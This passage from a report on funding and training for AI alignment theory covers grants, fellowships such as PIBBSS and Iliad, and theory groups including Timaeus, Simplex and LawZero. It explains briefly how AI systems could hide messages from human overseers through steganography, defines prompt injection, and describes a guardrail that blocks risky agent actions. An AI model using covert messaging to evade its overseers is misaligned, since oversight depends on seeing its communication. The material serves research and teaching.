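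The chief executive's letter suggests why the share may have been small. According to Coefficient Giving, more capable models were making experimental safety work easier in early 2025, so the main shortages were now of money and people, "no longer useful research paradigms". A funder that holds this view has little reason to pay for new paradigms. The view is hard to reconcile with the doubts about existing research that Open Philanthropy expressed in its moonshots section. The chief executive also warns that funders with a strategy often treat grantees almost as subcontractors. A list of 21 areas with detailed criteria carries some of that risk, though Open Philanthropy said it expected to fund some projects outside the list.

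### Larger grants without a call

By 2026, Coefficient Giving was making its largest grants for mathematical work through direct contact with founders. Its September update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), reports an initial $10 million grant to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation about it. It is about six times the size of Aaronson's grant. A separate $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is four times the planned budget of the entire 2025 call.

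These sums don't mean that theory now gets a large share of funding, because Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, up from $351 million in 2025. Redwood Research alone is to get more than $70 million over two years. Direct grants also favour people who can easily get a funder's attention, such as Fields medallists. An unknown mathematician with a good idea probably has a better chance in an open competition.

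In the same update, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a new call for founders who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. The 2025 call had also accepted single research projects. A theorist prepared to run an organisation could apply to the new call, but one who wants two years to work on a proof would probably need to find other funding.

### What smaller funders asked for

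Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on defending AI agents that operate computers, measuring privacy risks when several agents work together, and tracing harmful capabilities from one generation of models to the next. Another, "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses", sounds closer to theory. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI will read, such as a web page. A formal definition of a successful defence would let researchers try to prove that a system has such a defence.

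Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants in its next call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Applicants could request up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, over one to three years. The call was for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems. Theory that predicts how such systems behave would fit the call better than theory about idealised agents.

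The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and charities set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, had a narrower scope. Its calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and AI-generated content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists mostly practical projects, including tests of whether agents can carry out cyberattacks. The fund also supported a University of Toronto project on how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents, a subject with links to social science.

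Another source of money was FAR.AI, a research non-profit that received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it considered only people nominated by experts with strong track records, because it had too few staff to evaluate open applications. One of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, who is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any person. Nominations can bring in unusual work if the experts know about it, but they are unlikely to help a mathematician with no contacts in AI safety.

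The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that also supports neurotechnology, nanotechnology and longevity research, had looser limits on who could apply. Its *Secure AI Grant* offers a total of $4.5–5.5 million a year to individuals, teams and companies, with most grants between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, also offered office space and computing in San Francisco or Berlin. Through this call, Foresight aimed to stop a few organisations from controlling most of the computing, talent and decisions in AI. It gave priority to "AI-first projects" whose members would work at one of the two sites, which suits people building software better than it suits most theorists.

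The Long-Term Future Fund suited speculative theory better. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, and many went to early and speculative projects. A grant of that size can support a theorist for several months, since the work needs little equipment, but would cover little of the cost of a large experiment.

In 2026, however, EA Funds, the organisation behind the fund, announced that the fund was closing. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million, enough for only 23 grants of the old fund's average size, though it hopes to raise much more. Its grants will usually be under $150,000 and go mainly to technical AI safety and governance, and it has promised to tolerate failure.

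EA Funds also makes the best case for calls without a list of topics. Many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, which works only for ideas they have already heard of. EA Funds expects many of its best grants to be for things it would not have known to request. This applies well to theory, where the person with a new idea may be the only one who understands it. But the new fund's main purpose is to help start organisations that can absorb the large donations it expects from people who got rich from AI. Individuals can still apply, but funding a theorist who works alone does little for that goal.

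## Do fellowships bring researchers from other sciences into alignment?

An interdisciplinary fellowship pays a researcher from another field to spend a few months on an alignment problem with an experienced mentor. It can reach people who would never answer a call for proposals on AI safety, such as a biologist who has not thought about the subject. The PIBBSS fellowship has recruited scientists and philosophers from many fields since 2022. Iliad, a newer non-profit, runs courses and fellowships mainly for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Some PIBBSS alumni now work at AI companies and safety organisations, but nobody has measured how many would have done so without the fellowship.

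### From application to follow-on job

Ammann, now ARIA's director for Safeguarded AI, co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. The founders thought that people who study brains, evolution or economies might know things about intelligent behaviour that would also apply to AI. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship keeps the old name.

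The first cohort had 20 fellows. By PIBBSS's rough count, five came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics, with one chemist and one computational social scientist. The organisers had hoped for more people from law and political theory.

Applicants usually have a doctorate or are close to finishing one, but they don't need a project when they apply. For its latest cohort, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600–800 words, followed by rounds of interviews in which applicants develop a proposal and find a mentor. Because this matching happens before admission, a good applicant may be rejected if no mentor suits the project.

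Mentors are scarce, and in 2023, 18 fellows shared 11 mentors, according to a review by PIBBSS (2024). A few fellows worked without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only if they already liked the project and trusted the fellow to manage alone. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, used this background to investigate whether groups of language models can do things that a single, more powerful model can't.

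PIBBSS fellows start with a reading group on AI risk, then work on their projects for about three months. Since 2023 they have written reports at the start, middle and end, including a "pre-mortem" on how the project might fail, and presented their results at a public symposium. PIBBSS added this structure because the 2022 fellows had made progress but written up little of it. The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, which had led fellows to aim for full papers that they couldn't finish in one summer.

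Afterwards, fellows may return to their universities, take a job in AI safety or look for a grant. PIBBSS has also kept some researchers on as affiliates, usually for six months or more.

### What a fellow costs

In April 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the PIBBSS fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Four funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, had paid for the 2024 fellowship, and PIBBSS had cancelled that year's closing retreat to save money.

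Around the start of 2025, PIBBSS estimated in an appeal to donors that each extra fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. It asked for $3 million to run the whole organisation for 18 months, with 20 fellows and about seven full-time technical staff. If Open Philanthropy's money paid for one cohort of 20, it came to about $84,000 per fellow. Much of the difference from $30,000 would be staff and event costs, which hardly rise when one more fellow joins. An average grant from the UK's Alignment Project would pay for about 20 extra fellows at $30,000 each.

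In 2026 PIBBSS added a second cohort, in Cape Town, to its summer cohort in London. About 20 researchers were due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. This would be PIBBSS's first winter fellowship and its first in the Southern Hemisphere.

Principles of Intelligence also offers two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute for Research in Mathematical Sciences in Toronto, which give researchers more time than a three-month fellowship to learn a new field and prove something. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* describes the aim of the posts as rigorous mathematical foundations for interpretability. One suggested topic is the renormalisation group, which physicists use to identify which small-scale details of a system still matter at larger scales. A similar method for neural networks might show which of a model's many parameters matter for a given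 behaviour.

### Iliad's courses for mathematicians

Iliad grew out of a conference. In 2024, it invited more than 100 researchers to Berkeley for five days on singular learning theory, agent foundations and related subjects, with free tickets (Iliad, 2024). The third conference took place in August 2026, with a format that let participants propose and lead their own sessions. A smaller meeting on agent foundations, for about 35 people, was planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, according to David Udell, who writes many of Iliad's announcements.

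According to Iliad (2026), the organisation was founded in May 2025 and had 15–20 full-time staff by August 2026. Its main course, the Iliad Intensive, began in London in April 2026. For four weeks, students study one topic a day from ten until six, with more mathematics and less coding than in most technical AI safety courses.

The syllabus, which Iliad has published, covers the alignment problem and current methods, how neural networks learn, what their internal activity represents, agency, and the limits of safety guarantees. The section on agent foundations includes an argument that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. It will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and three pennies less. Iliad's text concludes that any agent that reliably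 avoids such losses must act as if it gives each outcome a consistent score.

A commenter objected to that conclusion. An agent can leave some pairs of options unranked, as in Ruth Chang's account of parity, and still avoid sure losses by refusing any trade that leaves it worse off than an option it gave up earlier. This matters for safety because some researchers hope to build agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. The person who replied accepted the point but noted that many real tasks, such as making as much profit as possible, do come with a complete ranking of options.

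Another module covers steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary text. Students learn why perfect secrecy requires

H(M) ≤ H(K),

where *H* measures information in bits, *M* is the hidden message and *K* is a random key that sender and receiver already share. Two AI systems that wanted to exchange 1,000 bits in a way that nobody could ever detect would need at least 1,000 secret random bits in common. Unfortunately, cryptographic methods get around this limit by hiding messages only from observers with realistic amounts of computing power, and every human overseer is such an observer.

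Iliad wrote the course in a hurry, and almost none of the April modules existed more than two days before they were taught. Participants generally recommended the course, but some criticised the teaching or the choice of topics.

### Selecting for mathematical strength

Iliad wrote in *Announcing* (2026), a notice of its autumn programmes, that it would select applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". The standard was not very high at first. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants in April, and told one person with undergraduate calculus and probability and some self-taught algebra and analysis that they would probably have got in. Applications per cohort then grew tenfold by September, which would mean about 400.

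This rule suits a course built around proofs, but it would exclude most of the philosophers and biologists whom PIBBSS recruits. It also can't show who will choose good problems, which matters a lot in a field where researchers disagree about what needs proving. Iliad mainly brings theorists into alignment research, while PIBBSS mostly widens the range of disciplines.

About 15 people took the course in June and 37 in August. Iliad hopes to run monthly cohorts in both London and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2027. If each cohort were as large as August's, the course would train almost 900 people a year, more than the about 600 who, by one count, worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Most trainees would presumably not find jobs in the field, at least not quickly.

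Iliad's announcements don't include a total budget or a list of funders. At $5,000 per person, the travel and housing allowances for the first three cohorts come to about $340,000. Nearly 900 students would need about $4.4 million in allowances, plus money for teaching, offices and meals. Iliad has made the expansion conditional on funding and has advertised for a grant writer.

### Ending with a grant proposal

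A researcher who finishes a fellowship may want to stay in alignment but have no salary. PIBBSS and Iliad designed a joint residency to address this problem. According to PIBBSS (2025), residents would spend six weeks in London, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, doing mathematical research with a mentor and turning it into a proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support.

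The announcement suggested 35 research topics and named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute as possible funders. These funders did not want to fund every topic. A proposal on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, would have had to meet Open Philanthropy's high bar for agent foundations. The AI Security Institute later dropped its planned second round for 2026. A resident with a good proposal could therefore have few funders to apply to.

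Iliad soon replaced the pilot residency with the Intensive and a separate Iliad Fellowship. The announcement omitted the number of residents who had won grants, the obvious measure of whether the design worked. The fellowship still includes the proposal and help with funding, according to a listing on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*.

| Programme | Length | Pay or allowance |
|---|---|---|
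| PIBBSS fellowship, London, summer 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month, plus housing support |
| PIBBSS fellowship, Cape Town | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, plus housing, workday meals and a return flight |
| Fields Institute postdoctoral post | 2 years | C$70,000–90,000 a year |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000 in total |
| Iliad Intensive | 3–4 weeks | $5,000 in total |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | 3 months | $6,000 a month |

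Iliad ran its first fellowship that summer with Principles of Intelligence and scheduled another for September. It then added cohorts starting in October, November and December, each lasting 11 to 14 weeks. The fellowship is harder to get into than the course. Iliad advised one applicant that they would need either substantial mathematical research experience or a good performance in the Intensive.

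Iliad (2026) justified the extra cohorts by saying that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so new researchers should start as early as possible. A similar worry about time had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to leave agent foundations. Starting people sooner helps only if some of the theory can become useful within a few years.

### Three results from the fellowship

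Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 PIBBSS fellow, wrote a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, because the company couldn't pay the full damages. Weil proposes combining strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, with punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger risk.

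Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $1 million. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $1 million, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe. The court would need a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the developer would need to have $1 billion.

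Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory in 2024. A central formula in that theory gives each possible solution a free energy of roughly

F = nL + λ ln n,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error and *λ* measures its effective complexity. An ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, favours solutions with low free energy.

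Suppose a complex solution has an average error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its *λ* is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, its better fit lowers its free energy by 10 and its complexity raises it by 69, so the learner selects the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, so the learner selects the complex one. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. Liokumovich derived further terms that the short formula leaves out, including the constant term. If that term added 20 to the complex solution's free energy, the switch would come at about 11,300 examples.

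Researchers hope to use this theory to anticipate sudden changes in what a network has learned. But real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, found in simulations of very small models that ordinary training sometimes behaved as the theory predicts and sometimes got stuck in ways that seemed to conflict with it.

Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into "features" that researchers try to match with concepts. Clarke found that features are not independent, and that some occur together far more often than others. If they were independent, two features that were each active on 1% of words would both be active on one word in 10,000. Because some features tend to occur together, researchers who interpret them one at a time may miss information that a group of features carries.

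A mentor described one interpretability result from the 2024 cohort as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is respectable for three months' work by a newcomer, but many other programmes train people to write interpretability papers. Weil's and Liokumovich's projects are better evidence for the fellowship's approach because they relied on expertise that few alignment researchers had. The best-known paper associated with PIBBSS, on how language models represent uncertainty, came from its affiliate programme. The paper's lead author, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, later founded the research organisation Simplex.

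### How many stayed?

PIBBSS reports that more than 73 alumni have moved into government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. It has placed people at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. But 73 is probably close to the total number of people who have completed the fellowship, since the first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total and a fourth followed in 2025. The four categories also cover nearly anyone with a research career, including fellows who returned to their original field.

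*Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives a better estimate, based on 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. The author classified the jobs using AI tools and personal judgement, and warned that the result was only a rough indication. Only 31 of the profiles were from PIBBSS, and the analysis does not give a separate retention rate for them. Three of the 31 had gone on to another fellowship.

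People who leave the field may also be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. The author estimated that the sample included between a third and a half of all alumni. If it included 40%, and 80% of those stayed, the share of all alumni who stayed could be anywhere from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the others stayed.

Even an accurate retention rate would not measure the fellowship's effect, because its applicants had already decided to spend three months on AI safety and many might have found another way in. Mathematicians have other routes, such as Tsimerman's institute, which launched in September 2026 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). PIBBSS believed that its first fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, mainly because many had known little about AI risk beforehand. This is plausible,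 but the organisers were assessing their own programme.

A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who reached the final interviews but were turned down because no mentor was available. These applicants would resemble the fellows in ability and motivation, and whether a suitable mentor had a free place would be partly luck. The test would still take years because each group would be small. If 16 of 20 fellows stayed in alignment and 12 of 20 rejected applicants entered it, the difference could easily be chance.

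### Do fellows drift towards language models?

Most jobs in AI safety involve experimental work on language models, so a physicist who joins to develop new theory may end up doing that instead. PIBBSS's project lists offer some support for this worry. Judging by their descriptions, language models were the main subject of five of the 18 projects in 2023 and six of the 12 in 2024. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but PIBBSS also reported more work on current machine-learning systems in 2024.

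The 2023 list included several projects in agent foundations. Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals, and Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would satisfy a demanding set of rules for making decisions. The closest equivalents in 2024 were Magdalena Wache's mathematical theory of causes at different levels of detail and Mateusz Bagiński's study of concepts such as mind and agency.

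Some of the shift was deliberate. After the first fellowship, PIBBSS worried that fellows knew too little machine learning to contribute to prosaic alignment, and it planned to teach them more. In its 2025 appeal, it agreed with theorists that safety guarantees need new concepts, but believed that experiments on current models could help produce them. It therefore pairs theorists with engineers. It also criticised much prosaic work, for example for relying too heavily on the labels people give to a network's features without trying hard enough to disprove them.

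That defence is reasonable for experiments that test a new theory, but it applies less well to a fellow who adopts an existing method. After the 2024 cohort, PIBBSS promised a better balance between technical and theoretical projects, which suggests that it accepted part of the criticism. The Toronto posts and the residency with Iliad are strongly mathematical, although the Toronto posts concern real neural networks more than idealised agents.

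More selective recruitment can't change the job market. Anthropic's fellowship has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, well over twice PIBBSS's total since 2022, and Anthropic's fellows work on the company's research priorities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 winners, most of whom were already in computer science or machine learning, from 240 applications.

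In response, Iliad is creating places for theorists to work. It has an internal research team, helps to start research organisations and is setting up an academic journal on alignment. The Intensive could still lead people into mainstream jobs if they find no funding for theory, because it also teaches mechanistic interpretability and the practical skills of training a network. In the summer 2026 PIBBSS cohort, exceptional fellows working with one agent foundations mentor might receive a further paid fellowship at the research group CORAL, but only if CORAL had the money.

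## How were the theory organisations founded from 2023 to 2025 funded?

Several small alignment theory organisations appeared between 2023 and 2025, giving theorists somewhere to work after a fellowship or a short grant. Timaeus and Simplex study what neural networks learn, LawZero is building an AI that predicts but has no goals of its own, and Orthogonal, CORAL and Dovetail work on agent foundations. Timaeus began with $143,000 and three years later merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant. LawZero started with $30 million. The agent foundations groups stayed very small, although the UK government funded some of their work.

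### What became of the older centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its agent foundations team in 2024, after employing researchers in that field for about a decade. That January, it had announced that its priorities would be policy first, public communication second and research third. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerously capable AI, so they wanted governments to halt the development of such systems.

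MIRI's former researchers then had to find their own funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $103,000 for the research of Sam Eisenstat, a former member of MIRI's team, and $54,000 for MIRI.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on theory, but most of its growth was in its evaluations team, which tested what models could do. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* lists $3,247,000 for that team, which soon became a separate organisation, METR. The theorists who remained at ARC received $197,000 from the fund in 2024, and the 2025 count of the field put ARC at four people. They look for mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that would predict when an unusual input will make it do something extreme. The problem of estimating rare failures, which Open Philanthropy starred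 in its 2025 call, came out of this work.

### Timaeus and the geometry of learning

Timaeus applies singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters produce almost the same behaviour. Some of these settings still work if they change a little, while others must be nearly exact.

The number λ measures this. Around a given solution, the volume of network settings that do worse by at most a small amount ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε shrinks this volume about a thousandfold when λ is 10, but about a quadrillionfold when λ is 50. Solutions with a low λ therefore take up much more room and are simpler in this sense.

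An ideal Bayesian learner weighs each solution by how well it fits the data and how much room it has. After *n* samples, a solution with average loss *L* gets a weight of e^(−nL) for fit. With *n* samples the learner can notice differences in loss of about 1/n, so the room that counts is about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, the formula that the PIBBSS fellow Yevgeny Liokumovich refined:

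F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner favours whichever solution has the lower *F*. Suppose there are a million samples, and one solution has a λ of 50 and another a λ of 10. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the simpler solution has an advantage of 40 × 13.8, or about 553. The complex solution cancels that advantage if it fits each sample better by only 0.00055.

The learner may strongly favour one solution, then favour another after seeing a little more data, because a free-energy difference of just 10 units makes one solution about 22,000 times as probable as the other. Timaeus hoped to detect such changes in real networks as they trained, an approach it called developmental interpretability. Developers could then examine a model when its way of solving a task changed, even if its test scores had hardly moved.

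Timaeus wrote in its launch post that this was a good investment if many of the important structures in networks form in phase transitions, and it made testing whether they do a top priority. Because a transition can occur without showing up in simple measurements, the researchers began with small networks, where they could establish definitely that transitions occur.

Timaeus began as a plan for six months of research. Four donors with budgets from the charity platform Manifund funded it in August 2023: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus announced its launch that October and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn.

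Timaeus's finances were still not secure. In February 2024 it had enough money to last until October and was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety. It also needed senior researchers and more computing power to study GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released five years earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $343,000 later that year. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an appeal to extend its funding to about a year, Timaeus offered projects on immediate safety problems and, eventually, evaluations based on understanding a model's internal workings. These projects brought the theory closer to the work most funders already funded.

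Manifund lists two larger grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, both from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* reproduces a record of two grants from January 2025 that total $1,557,000, so Manifund's smaller figure probably combines those two. Coefficient Giving said it funded Timaeus because the theory might explain how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour in new situations. Timaeus had raised at least $4.4 million in total by June 2026, when it announced that it was merging into Resolution.

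Manifund treats this as a spectacular return on its first grant. If Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, its annual funding grew 53-fold in three years. That is good evidence that the four donors could recognise a project that a large funder would later want. But it is little evidence of whether singular learning theory will help align AI, because the calculation measures success by the size of another donor's grant.

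### Simplex and hidden beliefs

Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded Simplex in 2024. They use computational mechanics, a physics theory about what an observer has to remember of the past to predict the future.

Suppose a machine prints an A, then a B, then an A or a B according to a coin toss, and repeats this cycle. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. If the first two letters are AB, the machine must have just printed its fixed A and B. The next letter will be a coin toss, and the one after that will certainly be an A.

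If the first two letters are BA, there are two equally likely explanations. Either the A was the coin toss and the next two letters are A and B, or the B was the coin toss and the next two are B and another toss. The next letter is again equally likely to be A or B, but the letter after that has only a 25% chance of being A. A reader who remembered only the odds for the next letter would lose the odds for the one after it.

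The reader's belief consists of three probabilities, one for each place in the cycle. It can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each new letter moves the point. AB puts it at a corner, and BA puts it halfway along one side.

Simplex's main finding is that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol builds such a shape in its internal activity. The network is never shown the hidden process, but researchers can read its belief about that process from its activations with a simple linear formula. Some processes allow infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal, and Simplex found the predicted fractals inside small transformers. In its appeal for funding, Simplex also said that when two beliefs, like AB and BA, give the same odds for the next symbol, the networks represented them differently in the earlier layers but lost the distinction in the last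 ones.

A model's internal state can reveal more about its predictions than its next word does, which is one reason to look inside it. The method also provides tests with known answers. If a sparse autoencoder can't recover the triangle from a network trained on the A-and-B machine, researchers have less reason to trust its results on a chatbot.

The founders acknowledged that their theory describes perfect prediction, while real networks predict imperfectly. They also acknowledged that some of what matters may depend on details of a network's design, which the theory doesn't cover, and that they had not yet shown that the approach works on models of commercial size.

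In 2024 Simplex had two people and wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave it some seed money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $74,000, which would have paid for about one researcher for a year. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview on Astera's website, reports that Astera, a private science foundation, was supporting Simplex by August 2025, but does not give the amount.

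### LawZero's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, about 50 times what Timaeus raised in its first year. Bengio expected the money to last 18 months, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025).

LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals or memory of its own and only to estimate how likely things are to be true, unlike the agents most AI companies are building, which pursue tasks. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes how Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for such agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

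For example, an agent tries to delete a folder it describes as a duplicate. From the file names and dates, Scientist AI gives a 95% chance that the agent is right and a 5% chance that the folder holds the only copy of a clinic's records. With a limit of 1%, the system would stop the deletion. A model trained to please people might have accepted the agent's description.

The limit is hard to choose. If an agent takes a million actions, each with a 0.5% chance of harm, all of them pass a 1% limit and about 5,000 cause harm. A limit of one in a million would reduce the expected number of harmful actions to at most one. But it would also block many useful actions and require accurate estimates of risks so small that there is hardly any evidence about them.

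The agent still has goals even though the guardrail has none. A capable agent may find harmful actions that a weaker predictor doesn't classify as harmful, so Scientist AI has to model the world about as accurately as the systems it guards against. This makes the project more expensive than most theory research.

LawZero had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). It later won one of the UK's Alignment Project awards, and in February 2026 it planned to grow to over 200 staff. In September 2026, LawZero announced funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which is more than US$200 million if the governments pay all of it (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the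 money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing system in Canada.

Canada's AI minister justified the grant partly as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". This is an industrial policy argument, which a mathematician with a theory of agents could not have made. The grant is also in tension with LawZero's reason for being a non-profit, which was to protect its research from market and government pressures, because two governments will have provided most of its money if the full sum arrives.

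### The agent foundations groups

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in Europe in 2023 to look for a goal that would be safe to give even a superintelligent AI. Her main proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), defines the goal through a person's hypothetical answers. Someone sits in a secure room with a question in a computer file, thinks for a week and saves an answer. The AI's goal would depend on what that person would have written if the file had contained a different question, such as what a superintelligent AI should do. The hypothetical person could also pass unfinished work to a copy of themselves in another week, so they could reflect for as long as they needed.

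Nobody would have to live through those weeks, because the AI would estimate what the answers would have been. Researchers like the idea because they could settle the definition before the AI became powerful. However, the definition has to pick out one file and one week from a mathematical description of the whole universe, and the person has to be wise enough to eventually produce a good answer.

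Leake wrote in *Orthogonal*, her announcement of the group, that several promising researchers intended to work full-time and that the group was looking for money. She already had a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a $55,000 grant to Orthogonal from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in July 2023. This was about an eighth of what the same fund gave Timaeus a few months later, and too little to fund a team. Orthogonal also planned to leave much of its work unlisted, in case it helped people build more powerful AI. That policy makes it harder to show donors a track record.

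CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Through its learning-theoretic agenda, it aims to develop one mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs. The theory would define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, and then what a training process must do to produce an aligned agent.

Existing learning theory falls short of this in several ways. Researchers can often use it to prove that a learner's results will approach the best possible, but usually only by assuming that the learner can recover from its mistakes. If a robot has two buttons, one that earns it £1 per press and one that destroys it, and it doesn't know which is which, trial and error can't guarantee a good result. Kosoy calls such dangers traps, and hopes to handle them with a theory of agents that reason about their own thinking.

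Other agents cause a different problem. A standard Bayesian learner must give some probability to a complete and correct description of its world, but it may be unable to represent one if that world contains an equally clever rival that is also trying to predict it. Kosoy and Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets the agent use partial descriptions and plan for the worst case they allow. Suppose the agent can earn £4 alone, or join a venture that pays it £10 if a rival cooperates and nothing otherwise. If it knows only that the chance of cooperation is between 30% and 80%, the venture's expected value is £3 in the worst case, so it works alone. If it learns that the chance is at least 50%, the worst case rises to £5 and it joins.

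The theorists then try to prove how well such an agent will do as it learns. Kosoy also thinks part of the agenda may explain why deep learning works, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees. Without one of those results, nobody would know how to build the well-behaved agents the theorems describe.

Kosoy's undated appeal for funds to hire a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, put CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one winner decides where it goes. The appeal raised nothing. CORAL needed five sources to pay two people, so it had little to spare for a third, though one failed appeal on one website is weak evidence about demand.

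Dovetail began when the independent researcher Alex Altair received a Long-Term Future Fund grant to pay one collaborator. His first fellowship ended up with four people and produced mainly LessWrong posts and a website. ARIA then gave the group a grant, and Dovetail (2025) advertised 10-week fellowships at a rate of £36,000 a year, or about £7,000 each, with plans to extend some to a year. Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead four to six people, all doing mathematics rather than experiments.

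One of Dovetail's projects concerns a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on how much a controller can achieve with the information it has. For example, suppose a dial with eight positions is set at random, and a controller can only turn it by a chosen number of steps. Turning it blindly leaves the position just as uncertain. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the position, so the controller can then set the dial to zero. With only one answer, it can at best narrow the dial down to four positions. Dovetail wants to extend the theorem from single actions to series of actions. Theorists might then be able to infer how much information an AI must have from how well it controls something.

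Dovetail has another project on agents' models of their environment, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme paid for one of the group's papers on this subject, as Harwood acknowledges. The project starts from a proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model. To extract the model, an outsider could offer the agent a choice between two goals: a lever works at most *k* times in 100 tries, or more than *k* times. If the agent changes its choice when *k* reaches about 70, it evidently expects the lever to work about 70% of the time. But few real agents can pursue so many contrived goals, so Dovetail is looking for a more plausible set that leads to the same conclusion.

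### Did the money follow experiments?

The table gives what the organisations and their funders have made public.

| Organisation | Started | Known funding | Size | Latest position |
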